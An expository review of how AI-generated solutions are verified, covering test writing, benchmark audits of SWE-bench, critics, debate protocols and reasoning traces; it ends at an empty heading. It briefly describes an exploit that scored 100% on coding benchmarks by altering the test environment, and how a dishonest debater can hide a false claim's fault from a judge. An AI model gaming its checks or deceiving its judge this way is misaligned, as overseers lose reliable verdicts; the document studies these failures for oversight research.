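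A fault that the tests trigger but don't detect suggests that their expected outputs differ from the reference solution's. If a test triggers the fault and its expected output matches the reference solution's, it fails on the faulty program and passes on the reference solution, which counts as a detection. Konstantinou and colleagues draw the same conclusion cautiously, because they did not examine the expected outputs directly.

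The models relied on the code even when they also had the description, which was a better source. With both, they detected only 1.9 points more faults than with the code alone, and 13.2 points fewer than with the description alone. Asking them to reason step by step, summarise the code first or check their own tests did not remove the disadvantage of seeing the code. Optional ignorance would require the models to be able to disregard the code, and they evidently could not.

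*The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng et al., 2026) cites the fall from 25% to 14% as support for its own finding that language models solving a problem in stages lose accuracy when each stage sees only the previous stage's output. In the most extreme case, a model solved 15.0% of a set of mathematics problems this way, and 55.5% when every stage could also see the original problem. The two results are only partly alike, because the remedies differ. Giving each stage the problem again restored accuracy in that study, whereas the test writers already had the task description in their conversation and did better when they could no longer see the code.

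A detection rate of 25% is still low. Suppose that 30% of programs are faulty, that all the faults are as hard to find as these, and that correct programs always pass. Of the programs that passed, 24% would be faulty with the better tests and 27% with the worse ones. Hiding the code nearly doubled the detection rate, but a verifier would still have little reason to trust a program that passed either set of tests.

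### A separate tester and a broken harness

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 build three small web services from written specifications, five times each, and write its own tests. All 15 programs turned out to be correct, passing a hidden set of tests. To find out how good the builder's tests were, Sion and April ran them on 46 altered versions of the services, each containing one deliberate fault.

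The builder's tests detected 85.1% of these faults. A separate tester, the same model in a new conversation, detected 95.4%. It first wrote tests from the specification alone, then added others after reading the code. The two did equally well on 34 of the faults, while the separate tester did better on 11 and the builder on one.

The improvement came from checking things the builder's tests left out, not from avoiding a shared misreading, since the builder had made no mistakes. For example, one service had to recognise a repeated payment request by the user who sent it, even if that user had started a new session. The builder's code did this correctly, but its tests never checked it. Over five runs, those tests never caught either of the two faults that tied records of these requests to a session, whereas the separate tester caught them in 6 of 10 chances.

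Here, a tester that had the code from the start detected 93.7% of faults, compared with 90.6% for one that saw only the specification. These testers saw correct code, while Konstantinou and colleagues' test writers saw faulty code, which would explain why the results seem to conflict. Correct code can suggest useful inputs without suggesting wrong outputs. A verifier doesn't know whether its code is correct, so it makes sense to use the order that Sion and April used for their best tester, which fixed the first set of expected outputs before seeing the code and then used the code to look for gaps.

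Using a different model did not help. GPT-5.5, working in the same two steps, detected 85.1% of the faults, the same as the builder. The study tested only one model from another company, so it can't separate the effect of a different origin from a difference in ability. It also could not show the main expected advantage of a different model, which is that it may not share the builder's misreadings.

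The study also shows how test execution can go wrong. Sion and April first counted 323 of the separate testers' tests as invalid because they failed even on the reference programs, but later found that 282 of these failures came from their harness, the program that runs the tests. Some of the tests needed arguments, and the harness called them without any, so they crashed whatever program they were testing. In one run, the builder noticed the cause and refused to change its code. A verifier that sees only "failed", with no explanation of the cause, cannot tell a broken harness from a broken program.

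After this correction, between 0.7% and 2.3% of the separate testers' tests were wrong. Most of these demanded behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords with characters that the system could not encode. Even rates this low can cause many correct programs to be rejected if a program has to pass every test. If each of 100 tests independently has a 0.7% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 50%. Requiring programs to pass every test from the best separate tester would have blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, while the builder's own tests blocked none. A verifier therefore does better to investigate each failure than to reject the program automatically.

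### Tests for work that leaves no single output

Many tasks for AI agents, such as changing a database, repairing a software project or creating a set of files, don't produce an answer that a verifier can compare with a stored one. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to check such tasks. They gave the models the task and its starting state, but no reference solution or attempt at it.

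They compared the verdicts of these programs with those of the benchmarks' official checkers, which they had first screened for errors. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and counted a missing verdict as an error. Coding agents are software that lets a model read files and run commands. On a benchmark of customer-service tasks, seven existing coding agents using the same model scored between 0.16 and 0.73, and the Veritas system scored 0.79 with that model. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the best existing agent scored 0.39 and Veritas scored 0.47.

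The generated checks mostly erred by being too strict. On Terminal-Bench, Veritas's checks accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Extra information could make this worse. Veritas gives the model a list of the evidence the check will receive, a library of rules for the field, and nine principles, one of which is to make each comparison as loose as possible while still separating right from wrong. With the list and the library but not the principles, its score on the customer-service tasks fell from 0.79 to 0.25, below the 0.56 of the agent it builds on. The model wrote more checks, and these rejected more correct work.

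Most attempts in the study were artificial, such as reference solutions, attempts that did nothing, or correct results with one damaged file. Real attempts can be wrong in subtler ways, so the false acceptance rate may be higher in practice.

A tester can sometimes get a correct expected output without solving the problem, by choosing the answer first and constructing an input that fits it. This is much easier than finding the answer for a given input. For example, one task was to write a program that locates damage on a plate. A check by the plain agent examined only the form of the answer, so it accepted a placeholder that always gave the centre of the plate. The check from Veritas put damage at chosen points and tested whether the program found them.

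In *Good Benchmarks*, an essay based on experience with Terminal-Bench, Bercovich (2026) warns that a tester who generates data from a hypothesis can build in an assumption that nobody else could know. The test then rejects every solution that is not based on the same assumption.

### Audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source software projects. A solver submits a change to the code, called a patch, and the benchmark runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. These tests are convenient, but the developers did not write them to judge other people's solutions.

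Bercovich explains that a test written by working backwards from one solution may demand details the task never mentioned, such as a particular library. By his rough standard, a task is clear if two experts could each write a checker from the description and any solution that passed one would pass the other. To investigate a suspicious test, he suggests temporarily adding the method and some hints to the instructions and letting an agent try again. If the agent still fails, the test may be at fault.

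Before SWE-bench Verified came out in 2024, 93 developers reviewed 1,699 SWE-bench tasks. According to Zhang, Bai and colleagues, the reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that could reject valid solutions, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from the remainder. A later audit found that 26 of these had tests that accepted wrong patches.

OpenAI examined the benchmark again in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and reported material problems in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The true share may be higher, because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. Its focus on tasks where a model failed helped it find tests that reject correct patches, but it could easily miss tests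 that accept wrong ones, since these make a model appear to succeed.

The same publication gives another reason to stop using the benchmark, which is that models may have seen the solutions in training. This contamination is a problem for measuring a solver's ability but not for checking a patch, because a memorised patch that fixes the problem is still correct.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the faulty tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading, and that OpenAI withdrew its endorsement. Both audits' percentages measure broken tasks rather than wrong verdicts, and a broken task may still give the right verdict on many attempts.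 For example, a test that insists on a particular function name rejects only the patches that use another name.

The way tests are run is another weak point in these benchmarks. Zhang, Bai and colleagues cite an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving a single task. It worked because the submitted work could change the environment in which the tests ran, and the benchmarks accepted whatever result came back. Better inputs and expected outputs would not prevent this, so the verifier has to run the tests somewhere the solver cannot alter.

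### Faster search and a wider range of solutions

Besides using test results to reach a verdict, the verifier can send a failing input and its expected output back to the solver as a counterexample. If the solver then succeeds more often, it may be finding acceptable solutions sooner, or the verifier may now be able to accept solutions to tasks that were out of reach before. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) separates these two gains in an experiment small enough to examine completely.

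The programs in the experiment take eight inputs, each 0 or 1, and combine them in pairs until one value remains. Each of the seven operations is AND, OR or XOR (which gives 1 if its two inputs differ). There are 3⁷, or 2,187, possible programs, and no two of them compute the same function. The solver must find the program that computes a hidden target function. The verifier compares each proposed program with the target on all 256 combinations of input values. It either accepts the program or returns the first combination on which the program is wrong, together with the correct output.

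Lu compared two ways of searching through the programs in the same order. A blind search submitted each program in turn until the verifier accepted one. This took 1,094 calls to the verifier on average, about half the number of programs. A guided search kept all the counterexamples it received and submitted only programs that agreed with them. It needed 10.42 calls on average and never more than 35. This average is close to what one would expect if each counterexample eliminated half of the remaining programs.

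Both searches found the right program for all 2,187 targets. A correct program agrees with every true counterexample, so the guided search never discards it. The counterexamples reduced the number of calls about a hundredfold but did not let the verifier accept any additional targets. Total work fell by less, because the solver still had to compare each program with its stored counterexamples before deciding whether to submit it.

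Stricter rules did reduce the set of possible targets to 81. Under these rules, the solver could change only the four operations that read the inputs directly, and the other three had to be AND. This excluded, for example, the function that gives 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. If the first four are 1 and the last four are 0, the right answer is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn two zeros into a zero, so the second half of the program gives 0, and so does the final AND. No counterexample can help the solver reach this target, but it can do so if it is allowed to change the final operation to OR.

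These results come from a simple search procedure with no language model, and from a verifier that checks every possible input. Because the verifier checks every input, giving feedback cannot lead it to accept a wrong solution. If the tests are incomplete, the same feedback can make them useless. If the author of the leap-year function learns that the answer for 1900 should be "no", they may remember the rule about centuries or just add an exception for 1900. Both versions pass the old test, so the verifier needs a new input, such as 2100, to distinguish them.

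## Critiques and debate

A verifier can run a program, but it has to read a proof, a contract or a conference schedule. A critic can help by reading the solution first and reporting a specific fault. This report, called a critique, may include a witness, meaning the details that let the verifier confirm the fault without searching for it.

### Accusations and witnesses

If a conference organiser has 100 requirements to check, a critic who says only that the schedule contains a conflict leaves the organiser to go through all of them. If the critic also says that Lee's panel starts before Lee's keynote ends, the organiser only has to compare those two times.

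A witness can also reveal a fault that the verifier would probably have missed. In the parity example, checking the endpoint and two random steps exposed the solver's one false step only 12.5% of the time. If a critic points to the ninth step, the verifier catches the fault every time with three reads. The verifier doesn't have to trust the critic, because the same three reads would expose a false accusation.

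This check confirms a fault in the running parities, but the announced parity may still be right. A careless solver might make two slips that cancel out. A verifier that rejects every claim with a faulty argument will therefore reject some correct claims.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 solutions are wrong, and a critic flags 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones. It flags 140 wrong solutions and 160 correct ones, so only 47% of flagged solutions are wrong. Without witnesses, the verifier must either reject all 300 or investigate them itself. If every flag comes with a witness, and the verifier can confirm the true witnesses and dismiss the false ones, it rejects only the 140 wrong solutions. Of the 860 that remain, 60 (7%) are wrong.

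The table compares this cautious critic with an eager one that flags 90% of the wrong solutions and 60% of the correct ones.

| Critic | Verifier's rule | Witnesses to check | Correct solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | Reject every flagged solution | 0 | 160 | 60 | 8.6% |
| Cautious | Reject if the witness holds up | 300 | 0 | 60 | 7.0% |
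| Eager | Reject every flagged solution | 0 | 480 | 20 | 5.9% |
| Eager | Reject if the witness holds up | 660 | 0 | 20 | 2.4% |

If the verifier rejects every flagged solution, it loses more than half of the correct ones with the eager critic. If it can check witnesses, the invented faults only take up time, and it accepts fewer wrong solutions. Real verifiers also misjudge some witnesses. If this one misjudges a tenth of the true witnesses and a tenth of the false ones, it rejects 48 correct solutions and accepts 38 wrong ones with the eager critic, compared with 16 and 74 with the cautious critic.

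Saunders and colleagues, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. McAleese and colleagues found the same for model-written code in *LLM critics help catch LLM bugs* (2024). But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reviewing this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), note that critics could also invent problems. Saunders and colleagues also found that larger models were better critics but wrote answers that were harder to criticise, so using a larger model for both roles doesn't necessarily make faults easier to find.

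### Valid critiques within a budget

A witness is useful only if the verifier can afford to check it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, build this limit into their definition of a valid critique. A verifier V with a budget B receives a question q, an answer a and a witness w, and carries out the procedure

Check_V(w; q, a, B).

V's check of a witness returns "upheld", "rejected" or "unresolved". A critique is valid if V upholds its witness within the budget. The definition assumes that V never upholds a false witness, which is realistic for a simple program but not for a person.

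An answer is critique-resilient if a given set of critics tries to fault it and produces no valid critique. It may still be wrong, since a better critic or a larger budget might expose an error. The approach also requires wrong answers to have witnesses, such as a counterexample to a lemma, that the verifier can check from a short excerpt. Marro and colleagues acknowledge that some fields, including those that depend on subjective evaluation, don't meet this condition.

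Critics may also object that an answer is obscure by pointing to a missing step or undefined symbol that prevents V from checking it within the budget. If V upholds the objection, the answer fails. Some correct answers will fail under this rule, but it stops a solver from escaping criticism by writing something nobody can follow.

Marro and colleagues tried the method on eight language models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote and answered one question in each of 44 areas of mathematics. The other models first looked for faults in the question and its answer, and a single upheld critique removed the question. They then answered the remaining questions, and the model that had written each question critiqued their answers. When it objected to an answer, the two models could argue for up to five turns each, and the uninvolved models voted. Unanimous votes were final. People with a master's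 degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided the rest, which took about 90 hours.

The resulting scores predicted 92.2% of outcomes on questions left out of the fit, compared with 64.6% for a prediction based only on the overall rate. The models' ranking also agreed fairly well with their results in three mathematics competitions (rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.85). When a language model replaced the human adjudicators, the ranking hardly changed, even when that model was GPT-3.5. This is encouraging for weak verifiers, but a ranking of eight models with very different abilities can stay the same despite many wrong verdicts if the mistakes don't favour particular models.

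Marro and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 in place of an answer key. It judged 16% of the weakest model's answers correct and 99% of the strongest's, but it agreed with between 88% and 96% of each model's critiques. Finding a fault therefore seems much easier than avoiding one, unless GPT-5.4 makes the same errors as the critics.

Marro and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question where no critic had proved either answer wrong. In 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), the answers contradicted each other, so at least one was wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included GPT-3.5 and at most 0.4% for pairs of the strongest models. Marro and colleagues suggest that fewer errors go undetected as models improve. This may be true, but the comparison can't detect an error that both models made.

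### When the solver criticises itself

The critic in a language-model system is often the model that wrote the solution. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025) tested this arrangement with a 2023 version of GPT-4 on puzzles that a simple program can check. In the Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points have the same colour. In Blocksworld, it must plan how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld presents the same kind of problem in unfamiliar terms.

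Stechly and colleagues had GPT-4 propose a solution, criticise it and try again, for up to 15 rounds or until it accepted its own answer. They compared this with using a checking program that never made a mistake. In one version, the program reported only that an answer was wrong, and in another it also identified the first error. In a third, GPT-4 received no feedback and made 15 separate attempts, and the program picked out any correct one. The table gives the percentage of 100 problems solved.

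| Task | Single attempt | GPT-4 as its own critic | Program reports "wrong" | Program names first error | 15 separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Self-critique made results worse on three of the four tasks. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct solutions, so it replaced good answers with worse ones. Its critiques often mentioned connections that didn't exist.

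A false-acceptance rate that seems tolerable for a single verdict can also be far too high when the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. In the Game of 24, GPT-4 accepted 10.4% of wrong expressions. If a solver submits 15 wrong expressions and the verifier's mistakes are independent, the verifier has an 81% chance of accepting at least one.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having a reliable checker and enough attempts, and that the content of the critiques mattered little. Three of the tasks support this conclusion, but in Blocksworld, naming the first error raised the share of solved problems from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% from separate attempts. A correct witness can thus help the solver as well as the verifier, at least when the solver can repair the fault. GPT-4's own error rates matter less now because later models are much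 better critics.

### Naming the right fault

A critic can correctly judge that a solution is flawed but misidentify the error. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) measured detection and identification separately. They collected long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields, along with experts' notes on the errors. Models released in 2024 and 2025 had to classify each solution as correct or flawed and identify the error. Another language model judged whether the error named matched the expert's note.

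On difficult medical questions, the best model named the expert's error in 80% of flawed solutions, compared with 34% for a clinician. On graduate-level science questions, the best model did so in 69%. When the model o3 could see the correct solution next to the flawed one, it reached 79%, so models had missed some errors that o3 could find with more information. On these questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at naming the errors.

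The hardest cases were arguments that reached the right verdict about a computer program for the wrong reason. The best model explained the faulty reasoning in 40% of them, and experts did so in 26%. Experts often disagreed about these cases, so part of the difficulty may be deciding what counts as the error.

A verifier that requires a true witness will reject some correct warnings if the critic often names the wrong fault. Suppose a fifth of the cautious critic's 140 flags on wrong solutions come with a false witness. The verifier then confirms only 112 of them and accepts 88 wrong solutions, which raises the share of accepted solutions that are wrong from 7% to 9.9%. It could investigate a flagged solution further when the witness fails, but this requires the search that the witness was supposed to make unnecessary.

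### Fresh critics and critics with a history

A critic that has seen several drafts of a solution can tell which faults the solver has already repaired, but it may also come to accept the result too readily. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe a system for research mathematics in which one copy of GPT-5.5-Pro writes a proof and another criticises each draft. The critic normally keeps earlier drafts in memory, but the system clears that memory every three rounds. If a critic that has seen earlier drafts accepts a proof, one that has not must also accept it before the system returns it.

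The system took part in FirstProof, a challenge with ten research problems, where expert referees judged the submissions. On the tenth problem, the critic with a history accepted drafts in seven rounds, and a fresh critic rejected every one. The referees agreed with the fresh critic. They found partial progress but required major revisions. The seven acceptances all concern one developing proof, so they aren't seven independent comparisons.

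Fresh critics made mistakes too. On the eighth problem, one accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim the cited works didn't support. On the third problem, the critics rejected every draft, although the referees judged the final one correct and in need of only minor revisions.

Schmitt and colleagues later gave GPT-5.5-Pro the failed proof of the eighth problem again. It pointed to the part containing the unsupported claim but recommended only minor revisions. It recommended major revisions after seeing a human solution, and agreed that the claim was unproven after reading the referees' reports. A critic can therefore find the faulty part of a proof without recognising how serious the fault is.

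A fresh critic also can't be expected to correct a misreading of the problem that it shares with the author. Before the challenge, Schmitt and colleagues ran the system on open problems from researchers. None of the 21 reviews they received reported that an output claiming to solve the stated problem was mathematically false, but two outputs solved easier versions of the problems. The critic had interpreted these problems as the author had, and only the researchers knew what they had meant.

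### Debate with a polynomial-time judge

The solver may have a good reply to a critique. In an example from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), Alice recommends Alaska for a holiday and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have wrongly dismissed Bali.

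Irving and colleagues propose training two models to play this kind of game. Both models answer a question and then take turns making statements, and a human judge picks the winner. Each model is trained to win, so it has an incentive to expose the other's false statements. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as an empirical question.

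They also prove that a judge that runs in polynomial time can settle NP claims with a certificate from one debater. If the debate has a polynomial number of turns and both sides play perfectly, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class that interactive proofs also cover.

Their example of counting primes shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven.

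1. Alice says that four are below 8 and three are from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. Alice says that one is from 8 to 11 and two are from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice says that one is 12 or 13 and one is 14 or 15. Bob disputes the prime in the last pair.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime and 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge checks that Alice's numbers add up at each step and that 15 is 3 × 5, so Alice loses. The debate found a witness by repeatedly halving the disputed range. For the numbers below 2³⁰⁰, this would take 300 rounds, and the judge would still test only one number. If Alice gives the true count and keeps answering truthfully, Bob cannot win.

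Sum-check needs only one prover, but it turns the computation into a polynomial, which requires an exact description of every step. Nobody can write such a description of a lawyer's judgment that a clause is clear. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) treat such judgments as a black box, which answers questions without revealing how it works. They note that the main theorems about interactive proofs and probabilistically checkable proofs fail for computations that use black boxes, but that competing debaters can still help a verifier check them. Competition may not always be necessary, since *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient single-prover protocols for such computations.

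Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels, which the debaters chose. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The experiment shows that debate can help a judge that sees little of the input. It doesn't test whether the judge can resist a false argument, because the debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about what a pixel showed.

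### Honest debaters with limited computing power

The PSPACE theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. In the prime example, Bob has to know how many primes each range contains, and the best known method for exact counts takes roughly 2¹⁵⁰ steps for 300-bit numbers. If real debaters can't do this work, a dishonest one may win.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras address this problem with doubly efficient debate. The honest debater must be able to win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose Alice carries out a long computation in which some steps require human judgment, and can produce a complete record of it. Bob can look for a step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. If he names one, the judge examines only that step, so checking the computation takes very little human judgment.

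For a computation with T steps and S units of memory, the debaters' work grows with T log T and the judge's with S log T. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the computation is, so a person could check a long contract by reading only a fixed number of its sentences.

Bob's task is manageable because Alice has already written out the whole argument. But this also limits the method, since a person must be able to check every step of her argument, given enough time. The method wouldn't work for a model that reaches a good answer but can't spell out its reasons.

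### Obfuscated arguments

Recursive debate avoids writing everything out, because Alice divides a claim into smaller ones and explains only those that Bob disputes. But Bob has to know which claim to dispute. In *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020), Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into parts so that both debaters know there is a fault somewhere but neither can find it.

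*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number x that is the product of two secret primes. Alice claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly find out that it isn't by using the Miller–Rabin test, but the test doesn't reveal a factor, and no known efficient method can find one. Alice divides the possible factors up to the square root of x into, say, ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and Bob doesn't know which. If he can only guess at random and Alice splits each range he picks into ten more, the chance that he has picked the range containing the factor in all of the first six rounds is one in a million.

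The judge could run the Miller–Rabin test in this case, but many false claims have no such test. If the judge ruled against Bob whenever he failed to find a fault, Alice could win with obfuscated arguments. Ruling against Alice in those cases would also be a mistake, because a sound argument has no fault for Bob to find.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol allows Bob, the estimator, to be uncertain about where the fault is. Alice, the prover, still divides the claim into smaller claims. Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, and how likely different combinations are. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. At each level, Alice earns a reward if Bob's estimates prove inconsistent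 in the direction she predicted.

In the example with ten ranges, Bob can give each of Alice's ten claims a 90% probability of being true and add that exactly one is false. This lets him reject the main claim without locating the fault. Alice can object that his estimate for one range is too low. She will probably be right, but his error is only 10 percentage points, so she gains little. If she hides the fault again at the next level, his error falls to about 1 point.

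Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy whose probabilities she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. Bob needs more computation than Alice, but he doesn't have to solve the problems that neither can solve.

For Alice to win reliably when she is right, her argument must meet two conditions, provability and stability. Provability means that she can correctly answer every smaller claim that comes up. Stability means that small doubts about these claims have a limited effect on the conclusion. If each smaller claim's answer changes with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a fixed number.

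Suppose an argument has ten steps and fails if any of them is false. If each step has a 1% chance of being false, the argument fails with a probability of up to 10%, so ρ is 10. An argument based on a majority can be more stable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give ρ as 4 when two-thirds of all studies show that a drug works. If each study then has a 1% chance of being overturned, the majority verdict changes with a probability of at most 4%, however many studies there are.

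If Alice's argument meets both conditions and the debate has d levels below the original claim, her expected reward for honesty is at least

1 / ρ^(d+1).

For ρ = 4 and d = 5, this is 1/4,096. Bob's strategy can reduce the reward for dishonesty to a small error η, which must be well below 1/4,096 for honesty to earn a clearly higher reward. The bound on Bob's computation grows with 1/η² and includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims at each level. With ten claims per level, this factor alone is about a billion. These are upper bounds, and real debates may need much less computation, but so far the theorem is only weak evidence that the protocol is practical.

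The protocol also rejects some correct solutions, because Bob can defeat Alice if every argument she can find is unstable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol can't distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. The guarantee against dishonesty doesn't require stability, but it holds only on average over problems, so it is weaker than the soundness of a certificate. The main theorem needed correction because an earlier preprint defined stability with the wrong kind of probabilities, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues report in the July 2026 version.

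### Weak judges and stronger models

These theorems don't show whether an actual judge makes better decisions after a debate. Elasky and colleagues tested this with language models on programming-contest problems and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new one.

Elasky and colleagues compared debate with consultancy. In debate, a strong model, the proposer, solved the problem and argued for its answer. A critic, using the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The judge could see the problem and the answer, so it didn't depend on the debaters for facts. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

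The models chose which side to argue. In some earlier experiments, the consultant had to defend an assigned answer that it might not have given on its own, which could make consultancy look worse than it would in ordinary use.

The study measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, the average of one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising wrong ones. Each score combines precision and recall, so a judge that accepts every answer gets a macro-F1 of at most 50%. The table gives the change from consultancy to debate in percentage points. It also shows how often judges worked something out for themselves instead of summarising the arguments, based on a review of transcripts with correct verdicts.

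| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checks, consultancy | Judge checks, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

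Debate clearly helped the first three judges, lowering their false acceptance rates by 7.3 to 10.0 points while leaving their false rejection rates about the same. With a simpler prompt, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by only 7.3 points, so the wording of the instructions accounts for part of its larger improvement. The last two pairs showed no significant change.

Elasky and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what it says. In both pairs without a gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did less checking of its own when a critic was present. The judge tended to report the critic's disagreement as one more opinion.

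The two conditions failed together, so these results don't show that both are necessary. If the critic is no better than the judge, even a careful judge may gain nothing, so the lack of a better critic might explain both failures. Separating the effects of the two conditions would require pairing a strong critic with a judge that doesn't check, and the study had no such pair. Elasky and colleagues describe their explanation as a hypothesis based on only five pairs.

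In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's. A judge that checks witnesses can improve on the critic by dismissing false objections, but the critics rarely raised any. Most of their mistakes were failures to object to a wrong answer, which gave the judge nothing to check.

Judges can also go wrong by adopting the proposer's framing, which Elasky and colleagues identify as the main source of error in the puzzles. Suppose that in each grid only the shape with a hole changes colour, but the proposer says that it is always the largest shape that changes. A judge may check that the largest shape has changed colour in the proposed answer and accept it without testing the rule against the examples. A critic can show the judge that the rule is wrong by pointing to an example where a smaller shape changes colour. In the programming problems, judges' errors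 came mostly from taking shortcuts.

When only the proposer explained its answer, judges were better at recognising correct answers to the puzzles but also more likely to accept wrong ones. In the programming problems, debate helped the larger Qwen pair more than adding another consultant instead of a critic did, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

In the successful pairs, judges who saw only the first statements from both sides reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique was therefore nearly as useful as a debate and took less computation. None of the models was trying to deceive the judge, so this result doesn't contradict the theory of debate. Replies may matter more when a critic invents convincing faults or a solver hides real ones.

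Earlier experiments gave mixed results. According to Elasky and colleagues' review, Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debate helped judges answer questions about a passage that only the debaters could read. Quotations from the passage give such a judge new information. When the judge can see everything, debate can only help it use that information better. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on tasks that included mathematics, coding and logic, and found smaller gains over consultancy. In two studies from 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult reading-comprehension questions.

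The comparison between critic and judge might explain some of these differences, but Elasky and colleagues caution that it is hard to apply to debates with assigned sides. They recommend making the comparison before using debate to judge new work. The comparison requires a sample of similar problems with known answers, which may be hard to obtain for the open-ended research tasks they hope debate will eventually help with.

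## Reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, shows the verifier the steps a solver wrote while reaching its answer, whereas a critique points to one place in a solution. Language models now write these traces for most hard problems, so one is often already available to the verifier.

A trace can turn one hard judgement into several easy ones. Someone who can't multiply 47 by 86 in their head may still be able to check that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the two add up to 4,042. But a reader may also treat a trace as a sign of quality. If they accept the answer because three tidy lines of working suggest that the solver knew how to multiply, without checking any of the lines, they would also accept a wrong answer such as 4,142 from an equally tidy trace.

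### Right answers from wrong steps, and the reverse

A solver who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4, but the step is invalid, because crossing out the threes in 13/39 gives 1/9 instead of 1/3. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) point out in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* that training usually rewards language models for their final answers and not for their reasoning, so models can produce correct answers with flawed traces.

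A trace can also pass every check and still lead to a wrong answer if it leaves out an assumption. Suppose a model justifies the conference schedule by writing that Lee's keynote ends at 10:30, that Lee's panel starts at 10:45, and that Lee can therefore attend both. The organiser confirms both times. But the conclusion also assumes that Lee can get from one room to the other in 15 minutes, which the trace never mentions. If the panel is on another campus half an hour away, the answer is wrong.

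In an example from Tu and colleagues, the false premise is visible in the reasoning trace. A model had to name the girl in the video for Green Day's song "21 Guns". It first placed the song on the wrong album, then introduced a fan called Amanda Kessel and built a story around her. The right answer was Lisa Stelly, but a judge who doesn't know this will find no contradiction in the story.

### Judges with and without the trace

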